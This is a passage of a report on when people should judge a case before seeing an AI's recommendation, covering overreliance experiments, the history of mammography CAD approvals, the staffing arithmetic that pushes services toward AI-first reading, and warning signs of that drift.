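When the aim was immediate accuracy, the software mostly gave a recommendation and explanation if the AI was right, and no help if it was wrong. In a test with 316 new people, participants were significantly more accurate with this approach than when they were always shown the recommendation. People who enjoyed thinking scored 75% with it, compared with 59% for people working alone and 71% for the AI alone. In a second experiment with 964 people, the software's choices again led to better accuracy. Choices designed to help people learn worked only for some participants, and only in the first experiment.

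These gains probably overstate what a service could achieve, because the software had data showing whether each AI answer was right. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't realistic. A working service could only estimate the AI's reliability, so it would sometimes hide good advice or show bad advice.

Swaroop and colleagues describe a study in which Noti and Chen trained a program on past decisions about reoffending. The program showed the AI's recommendation only when it estimated that the AI was more likely to be right than the person, and this improved overall performance.

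Learning from the service's own data also takes a lot of cases. The 142 people made an average of about 13 decisions for each combination of the 64 situations and four kinds of help. That is too few to tell whether people are right 60% or 75% of the time for any one combination. A service with fewer cases would do better with one or two simple rules, such as requiring first answers when the AI's confidence is low.

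### How a partial rule can backfire

All these savings depend on people treating each case on its own, but people may instead adjust to the mixture. Swaroop's experiments included a mixed condition, in which each puzzle was randomly assigned to have no AI, concurrent display or the human-first order. The second experiment gives separate times for the mixed puzzles.

| Seconds per puzzle | Same order throughout | Mixed condition |
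|---|---|---|
| Concurrent display, no timer | 76 | 60 |
| Human-first, no timer | 79 | 95 |
| Concurrent display, timer | 41 | 43 |
| Human-first, timer | 55 | 66 |

Without a timer, people in the mixed condition overrelied significantly more on concurrent advice than people who saw it on every puzzle. They also seemed to answer those puzzles faster. Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect, in which people rely on help more when they get it less often. They found no such effect under time pressure, perhaps because people with constant help were already overrelying on it.

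If a service applied the rule to a fifth of its cases and its staff behaved like the untimed puzzle solvers, the average time per case would be 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60 = 67 seconds, nine seconds less than with concurrent display on every case. A manager could easily mistake this for greater efficiency, but the average would fall only because staff had become less careful on the other cases.

In the first experiment, the mixed group was also significantly less accurate under time pressure, scoring 0.65, against 0.72 for concurrent display and 0.75 for the human-first order. This was partly because people in the mixed group had no AI for about a third of their puzzles, and people who never had it scored only 0.59. The average of the other three groups is 0.69, so the mixing itself accounts for perhaps four points of the loss, and that could be chance.

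A service that varies only the order would still show the AI's output on every case, so help would not be scarce and the effect might be weaker or absent. People who have just worked through a demanding case may instead feel entitled to put less effort into the next. Ashktorab and colleagues found that, with one of their forcing designs, people used more AI text on tasks without the forcing step, and they suggest this may have been to make up for earlier effort. But people might use more AI text whenever nothing slows them down, whatever they did before.

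Forcing can also fail in the cases where a service uses it. In a 2026 study by Vejandla's team, 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with help from a biased AI. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people who get less enjoyment from thinking. In the experiment with descriptive flags, which concerned similar emergencies, the flags preserved unbiased decisions. A service worried about a biased AI may therefore gain more from changing the AI's output than from making people pause before they see it, though nobody has shown this by comparing the two on the same cases.

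### Choosing a cheaper design

| Choice | Time it saves | Protection it gives up | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One click instead of a separate form | Data entry | Reasons, locations and small changes of mind | Indirect; longer responses showed no clear benefit in two experiments |
| Random sample of cases | In proportion to the cases left out | The rule's benefit on those cases | Calculation; behaviour on the other cases may change |
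| Cases where the AI is unsure | In proportion to the cases left out | Protection when the AI is confidently wrong | Exploratory puzzle results on hard cases |
| Disagreements only | Review of agreements, often brief | Details that could improve a matching answer | Kokje and colleagues: similar accuracy to concurrent display, no times |
| Flags instead of recommendations | Possibly some reading | Perhaps the influence of correct advice | Flags prevented bias among 954 people |
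| Output on request | Review whenever people don't ask | The recorded first answer, and help for people who are confident but wrong | Kokje and colleagues: requests on 27% of pairs, similar accuracy |
| Software chooses the help | Depends on whether time counts in the reward | Good advice that it wrongly hides | Buçinca and colleagues: more accurate, but the software knew when the AI was wrong |

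### Applying the rule to a fifth of cases

Suppose a service handles 1,000 cases a day with concurrent display. Its AI is right on 70% of the 200 cases where its confidence is lowest and 95% of the other 800, or 90% overall. As in the earlier staffing example, answering first takes 17 extra seconds, raises accuracy by 10 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 2 points when the AI is right.

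| Cases that need a first answer | Extra staff time per day | Errors avoided per day |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 4.7 hours | −8 (the rule adds errors) |
| A random 200 | 57 minutes | −1.6 (the rule adds errors) |
| The 200 with the lowest AI confidence | 57 minutes | 3.2 |

Spending the 57 minutes on a random sample does harm, but spending them on the uncertain cases helps, with each avoided error taking about 18 minutes. If reviewing the output takes as long as in the earlier illustration, showing it only when it disagrees with the person's first judgment would save another 3 seconds per case and reduce the total to 47 minutes.

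Staff would soon realise that a request for a first answer means the AI is unsure. To make this less obvious, the service could replace 50 of the 200 cases with random ones from the other 800. If the AI is still right on 70% of the remaining 150, the rule avoids about 1.7 errors a day instead of 3.2, and each error avoided takes 33 minutes. That much time is hard to justify unless the service also uses the random cases to monitor the AI.

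The larger risk is that staff will accept more of the AI's mistakes on the 800 cases without the rule. The AI is wrong on 40 of these, so if staff accepted its mistakes 8 percentage points more often, they would make 3.2 more errors a day and cancel the whole benefit. They might also accept more of its 760 correct answers, and each percentage-point increase would avoid 7.6 errors a day. The service therefore has to measure how often staff accept both wrong and correct answers.

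If staff accept 40% of the AI's wrong answers before the change, detecting a rise to 48% afterwards takes about 600 wrong answers from each period. At 40 wrong answers a day, each period must last at least 15 working days, and the service must later find out the right answers.

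## How cost pressure moves services toward AI-first use

A service can lose a human-first rule without anyone deciding to abolish it. The change probably starts with a backlog. Managers let staff see the AI's output from the start when the queue is long, and this concurrent display then becomes the normal setting. The next staffing plan assumes the faster working time, so restoring the rule would mean hiring people. Staff who are still short of time can then start checking only what the AI has marked, which makes the work AI-first.

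No published study appears to have followed one service through all four steps. The best-documented change of this kind was in a type of product, CAD for breast images, which manufacturers first sold as a check on a finished reading and later as a way to read faster.

### CAD as a check on a finished reading

The FDA approved the ImageChecker M1000 for mammograms in June 1998. The FDA (1998) described the radiologist reviewing the mammograms in the usual way, switching on the software's marks, and then looking again at the marked areas on the original films. In studies of the device, detection rose from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. The FDA estimated that radiologists had overlooked about half of the cancers they missed, while the other half had looked benign. The radiologist read first because the software was meant to catch oversights in a finished reading.

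Later products also had radiologists read the images before seeing the software's marks. iCAD's Second Look, approved by the FDA in January 2002, printed its marks on paper for the radiologist to consult after the first reading, according to Innolitics, which republishes FDA records. CAD for lung scans followed in July 2004, and FDA's *ImageChecker® CT CAD Software System (Model LN-1000)* describes the same sequence. Innolitics' *PARASCRIPT ACCUDETECT 6.1.0* shows that in 2013 the instructions for another mammography product still had radiologists read each case conventionally first.

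Cost pressure first affected how many people read each mammogram, not when they saw the marks made by computer-aided detection (CAD). AuntMinnie (2008) reported on a trial led by Fiona Gilbert of the University of Aberdeen, in which 28,723 women had their mammograms read both by two people and by one person with CAD. Two people found 7.06 cancers per 1,000 women, and one person with CAD found 7.02. The single reader's recall rate for further tests was about half a percentage point higher, which is some 144 more women in a group that size.

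Gilbert's team noted that double reading is often hard to provide because it is costly and needs two readers. They left each programme to weigh the savings in reader time against the price of the software and the extra recalls. A programme short of staff can therefore lose one independent human judgment from each case, even if the remaining reader follows the instructions perfectly.

### Approval on reading time

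In November 2016, the FDA approved QVCAD, software for automated breast ultrasound, which produces a large stack of images that takes minutes to read. Its manufacturer, QView Medical (2016), called it the first CAD system with FDA premarket approval for concurrent reading. Four months later, the FDA approved iCAD's PowerLook Tomo Detection for tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that shows the breast in thin layers. The software blended iCAD's marks, which had once come out on paper after the reading, into an image that radiologists used from the start.

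Each manufacturer ran its own study for approval. Radiologists read the same cases with concurrent CAD and without CAD, at least four weeks apart. The study had to show that they were faster with CAD and not meaningfully less accurate. The figures below come from two FDA summaries, one reproduced in Innolitics' *QVCAD SYSTEM* and the other published as FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2017). The accuracy score is the area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect reader and 0.5 for one who guesses.

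| | Breast ultrasound, QVCAD | Tomosynthesis, PowerLook |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the study | QView Medical | iCAD |
| Radiologists and cases | 18 and 185 | 20 and 240 |
| Time saved per case with CAD | 71 s, or 33% | 19.6 s, or 29.2% |
| Accuracy score, without / with CAD | 0.749 / 0.735 | 0.841 / 0.850 |
| Cancers found, without / with CAD | 59.0% / 54.6% | 84.7% / 87.1% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared, without / with CAD | 85.5% / 89.0% | 52.7% / 50.9% |
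| Tested human-first order | No | No |

Neither study included a human-first arrangement, so they can't show how reading before seeing the AI's answer would change the time taken or the number of cancers found. The FDA recorded no disclosable financial interests among the investigators, but the manufacturers chose the comparison.

The ultrasound study narrowly met the accuracy requirement. The FDA allowed a loss of up to 0.05 on the accuracy score, and the data were consistent with a loss of up to 0.044. Another analysis excluded women with an earlier breast procedure, for whom this type of ultrasound is not recommended. That left only 16 cancers, and the possible loss rose to 0.064. With so few cancers, the result is weak evidence of harm, but it doesn't confirm that accuracy was unaffected.

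The published version looks more favourable. Walter's *Radiologists can reduce ABUS interpretation time by using concurrent-read CAD system* reports that the accuracy score rose from 0.828 to 0.848 and the average time fell from 3 minutes 33 seconds to 2 minutes 24 seconds. The times are within two seconds of the FDA's. The accuracy scores probably differ because the FDA's main analysis excluded 21 cancers in women whose mammograms had already prompted further tests.

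With QVCAD, radiologists called fewer women's scans abnormal, so they missed slightly more cancers and raised slightly fewer false alarms. Both changes could be due to chance. They would also be expected if radiologists took the absence of a mark as reassurance, which the FDA summary lists as a risk. QVCAD's circular marks appeared in only 71% of the women with cancer. It also darkened suspicious areas on an overview image. These darkened areas caught 97% of the cancers but also appeared in 94% of healthy women.

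The tomosynthesis saving has other limits. The radiologists knew they were being timed and that the software was supposed to make them faster. The study timed only how long they viewed images, not how long they took to record findings, so the percentage saving on a whole case would be smaller. The FDA also noted that the study analysed speed and accuracy separately, so a fast reading counted in the software's favour even if it was wrong.

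*Decrease in interpretation time for both novice and experienced readers* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2019) found a smaller saving with a different tomosynthesis system. Four radiologists took 72 seconds per case without CAD and 62 with it, a reduction of 14%. A department that budgets for the 29.2% saving could therefore get only about half of it.

Between 1998 and 2017, the main argument for CAD changed from finding more cancers to reading faster without finding fewer. The FDA counted the shorter reading time as a benefit in itself, because radiologists could review more patients' images. Concurrent output also became more detailed, with iCAD's next version giving every finding and every case a score from 0 to 100% for the likelihood of cancer, according to Innolitics' *PowerLook Tomo Detection V2 Software*. A radiologist who sees a score for the whole case before forming an opinion has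 more to anchor on than one who sees only marked areas.

### From an exception to a staffing plan

Health Imaging reported on a breast ultrasound study in which six radiologists at Xijing Hospital in China read images without CAD, with CAD results displayed concurrently, and with CAD results shown only after their own reading. Concurrent display was 27 seconds faster than human-first reading and 16 seconds faster than reading without CAD, so human-first reading took 11 seconds longer than unaided reading. The accuracy score was 0.91 for human-first reading and 0.90 for concurrent display.

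In an editorial on that study, the radiologist Priscilla Slanetz wrote that the time saved would allow "higher throughput with no need to increase radiologist staffing". She was thinking of laws that might require ultrasound for many more women. Her reasoning is the fourth step in the route to AI-first use, though she was proposing it rather than reporting what a hospital had done.

The evidence for each step differs in kind:

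| Step | What is documented | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog or shortage | Gilbert's team cited cost and the need for two readers when proposing one reader with CAD | Shortages lead services to change the order too |
| Exception for busy periods | One of Browning's hospitals gave up the human-first phase after 11 cases because of the time it took | Managers allow exceptions when queues are long, and the exceptions outlast the queues |
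| Output shown by default | Manufacturers have sold CAD approved for concurrent use since 2016 | Services adopt the product's default without considering the order |
| Staffing based on the faster time | Slanetz expected higher throughput without more radiologists | Services set quotas or leave posts unfilled on that basis |

Gleeson and colleagues describe how the second step could happen without a manager's approval. If AI takes over part of the teaching role of senior radiologists, trainees may reach their on-call shifts with less experience and base their reports on the AI's results. This would be "off-label" use, meaning the product isn't approved for it. They present this as a possibility and give no figures on how often it happens.

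Once a department has set its staffing for concurrent display, returning to human-first reading is expensive. At the reading times in the QVCAD study, a radiologist can read 25 examinations an hour with CAD and about 17 without it. Human-first reading includes reading each examination in full without CAD, so a department staffed for 25 an hour would need at least 49% more reading time.

A partial exception can grow into a full one by the same arithmetic. Suppose human-first reading takes 226 seconds, which is the 215 seconds of unaided reading in the QVCAD study plus the 11 seconds from Xijing, and managers allow concurrent display, at 144 seconds, for 40% of examinations. The average is then 193 seconds, and the next staffing plan allows that much time per examination. If the number of examinations rises by 10% and the number of staff doesn't, only 176 seconds are available for each, and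 the service must use concurrent display for 61% of them to keep up. After a second rise of 10%, the share is 81%. The percentages are illustrative, but the same growth can occur wherever staffing plans are based on recent average times and workload grows faster than staff.

### Where services now put the AI's answer

PRAIM, a German mammography study of more than 460,000 women, 119 radiologists and 12 screening sites, shows that one product can combine AI-first and judgment-first reading. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the AI gave a result only when its confidence was high. It tagged some examinations as normal and flagged others as suspicious, as a "safety net".

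A safety-net warning can appear after the radiologist has called an examination normal, as in a human-first workflow, but a normal tag can shorten the reading only if the radiologist sees it before or while reading the examination. This may partly explain why PRAIM's radiologists read tagged examinations faster.

Between July 2021 and February 2023, 260,739 of the women had AI-supported readings. The review *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease* gives their cancer detection rate as 6.7 per 1,000, 17.6% higher than in the group with conventional double reading, or about one more cancer found per 1,000 women. It also reports fewer recalls. Since the comparison group had no AI, the result doesn't separate the effect of the normal tags from that of the safety net. A programme that wanted independent judgments could test the safety net alone to find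 out how much of the gain remained, but it would give up whatever time the tags save.

British researchers have studied another response to the shortage of readers, replacing the second of two readers with AI. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a publicly funded study, used past mammograms from 50,000 women at two English screening centres and included arbitration, the step that settles disagreements between readers. The first reader can still judge without the AI, as long as the software doesn't reveal its result early. A programme can therefore save staff time by using fewer people per case rather than by changing what each person sees first. Any estimate of that saving has to account for arbitration. The programme also has to set up the software locally. In the study, the developer used 10,000 other women's cases from each centre to choose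 the AI's threshold for recalling someone.

When AI drafts part of the report, it is harder to ensure that radiologists judge before they see its answer. Gleeson and colleagues expected in 2023 that reports combining radiologists' text with forms filled in by AI would become the norm. A radiologist who opens a form with the findings already entered is working AI-first. The software could instead hold back the draft until the radiologist has recorded a short impression. This would still save typing time, but would lose any time saved by a shorter search of the images.

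AI-first work is already widespread in data annotation, the labelling of examples to train AI systems. In pre-annotation, an AI suggests the labels and people correct them. Beck and colleagues write that labelling that once took weeks can now take days, and they cite a 2023 study by Mikulová's team as evidence that pre-annotation saves time and money. Their own experiment did not test a human-first alternative.

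They also explain that the harm may go unnoticed because projects often judge quality by how far annotators agree with one another. Annotators who have all seen the same suggestion can agree because they all accepted the same mistake. An older study they cite found that errors were more systematic in pre-annotated data and more random when people worked alone. A manager would see the time saving within days and might take the higher agreement as a sign that quality had improved too.

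A human-first rule is hardest to keep when staff use AI summaries of long case files. To judge an asylum claim first, a caseworker would have to read the interview record before opening the summary. That would remove nearly all the saving, because the summary is meant to replace that reading. The service could ask for full readings on a random sample of claims to check what the summaries had left out, but it couldn't honestly describe the remaining decisions as human-first.

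### The case for letting the AI go first

People who favour the shift argue first that delay also harms patients. If a screening programme can't recruit enough radiologists, a rule that lowers throughput means some women wait longer or aren't offered the examination at all. Slanetz described the time saved as a way to give more women access to ultrasound screening. On this view, comparing the accuracy of two reading orders is misleading if one of them leaves some women unexamined.

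The second argument is that a human-first rule can add errors once the AI is accurate enough, as the break-even calculation showed. PRAIM's higher detection rate in everyday screening gives this argument some support, although two radiologists still read each examination.

Both arguments have merit, but neither justifies using the manufacturers' figures to decide whether people should judge before seeing the AI's answer. The 71 seconds in the QVCAD study is the time saved by using the software rather than working without it. In the Xijing study, AI-first use saved 27 seconds per case compared with judging first. If 27 seconds per case determine whether patients are seen in time, the service has very little spare time, and it could first try to save those seconds on data entry or settling disagreements.

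The accuracy argument also depends on the AI performing as well locally as it did in the studies. Gleeson and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 European-approved AI products for radiology, 64 of which had no scientific evidence of efficacy. A service that stops asking staff to judge before they see the AI's answer loses one of its best ways of noticing that a product works badly on its own patients.

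### Labels, law and fairness

Product labels partly counter this pressure. The FDA moved ImageChecker and similar products into a lower-risk class in February 2020. The rules for that class require manufacturers to describe the intended reading protocol in detail in the labelling, and to show that the product improves readers' performance when they follow the instructions. As worded, this requirement is stricter than the one QVCAD met in 2016, which allowed a small loss of accuracy in return for speed.

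FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), non-binding guidance for manufacturers, lists the timing of the output, "concurrent or second read", among the factors that can affect clinical performance. A hospital that buys a second-reader product but displays its marks from the start is therefore using it in a way the approval study may not have tested.

The protection depends on the label of the product a service buys. If the product is approved for concurrent use, the correct protocol is to show the AI's output from the start. The FDA also does not monitor every reading. Its 2016 approval order for QVCAD required the manufacturer to report sales figures and serious incidents, but not how closely radiologists followed the reading protocol.

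Even labeling for concurrent use requires a full examination. PowerLook doesn't detect microcalcifications, so its instructions require the radiologist to review the whole set of images. The FDA accepted the risk of overreliance partly because the radiologist always makes the final decision. That is a weak safeguard against a shortened search, because a radiologist can't judge an unmarked area they never looked at.

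Legal risk could make a hospital more or less willing to record what radiologists think before they see the AI's answer. Gleeson and colleagues write that, for medicolegal reasons, reports must identify everything an AI contributed, and that services need logs linking the AI's output to a precise date and time. A human-first record would also include the radiologist's first answer. After a missed cancer, that record could show that the radiologist had examined the case independently. It could also show that the radiologist was right at first and then changed the answer to match the AI's mistake. A hospital that fears having to disclose such a change may prefer not to collect first answers, even though it needs them to find out whether the AI misleads its staff.

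Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the European Union's AI Act will require providers to design those systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to overreliance and override the output. The Act does not specify whether people should judge before or after they see the output, so a service could meet these requirements while showing it from the start. The service's strongest argument for a human-first rule would be evidence that its own staff miss the AI's errors when they see the output from the start.

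The people affected by decisions may not object to the AI going first. *Who Leads the Dance?* (Ling, Shao and Cai, 2026) reports three online experiments on investment, product recommendations and promotion at work. Participants judged the process fairer and were more satisfied when the AI acted before the human than when the human acted first. The difference was larger when the outcome was bad for them or when they thought the AI was less capable.

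One explanation is that people want a human to make the final decision. Putting the human first in a two-stage process can leave the final step to the AI, but in a human-first workflow the person also decides last. The experiments don't establish how people would rate that arrangement, and none of them concerned medical care. A service that wants to reassure patients should at least tell them who decides last, since saying only that "a person looks first" could mislead them.

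### Signs that a service is drifting

The clearest sign that a service is moving toward AI-first use is a staffing plan that allows less time per case than staff need without AI. At 215 seconds per unaided ultrasound reading, one person can fully examine at most about 17 cases an hour before seeing the AI's marks. If the rota schedules 20 an hour, the service has already stopped planning for human-first work, even if its written protocol still requires it. Managers can check for this by comparing the average time measured for unaided readings with the time the rota allows.

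Other signs appear in records that most services already keep or could easily collect:

- **Exceptions outlast the backlog.** The share of cases with output shown from the start stays high after the queue has returned to normal, or the exception has no end date.
- **The wrong saving appears in the budget.** A business case uses the difference between working with and without AI to estimate what the service would gain by dropping the first answer.
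- **An update changes the display.** A new version shows marks on opening, adds a score for the whole case or fills in the report, and nobody times the work or checks accuracy again.
- **Nobody has a recent unaided baseline.** New staff have always worked with the output in view, so the service can't tell how well or how fast they judge alone.
- **Drafts go out unchanged.** The share of AI-written reports or summaries that staff approve without edits rises, while independent checks find no matching improvement in the drafts.

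None of these proves that decisions have become worse. A rising share of unedited drafts, for example, may mean the software has improved. To find out, the service can withhold the output on a small random sample of cases until staff have answered, and compare those cases with the rest. The sample has to include busy shifts, because managers are most likely to have suspended the rule then.

If the service allows exceptions, it can limit them in advance by setting the queue lengths at which an exception starts and ends, and by naming a person who has to approve any extension. It should also base staffing on the human-first time alone, without averaging in the faster cases. In the ultrasound example, that means planning for 226 seconds per examination instead of 193, or about 17% more reading time. A service that can't staff those hours can openly apply the rule to fewer cases, choosing the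 ones where judging before seeing the AI's answer helps most.
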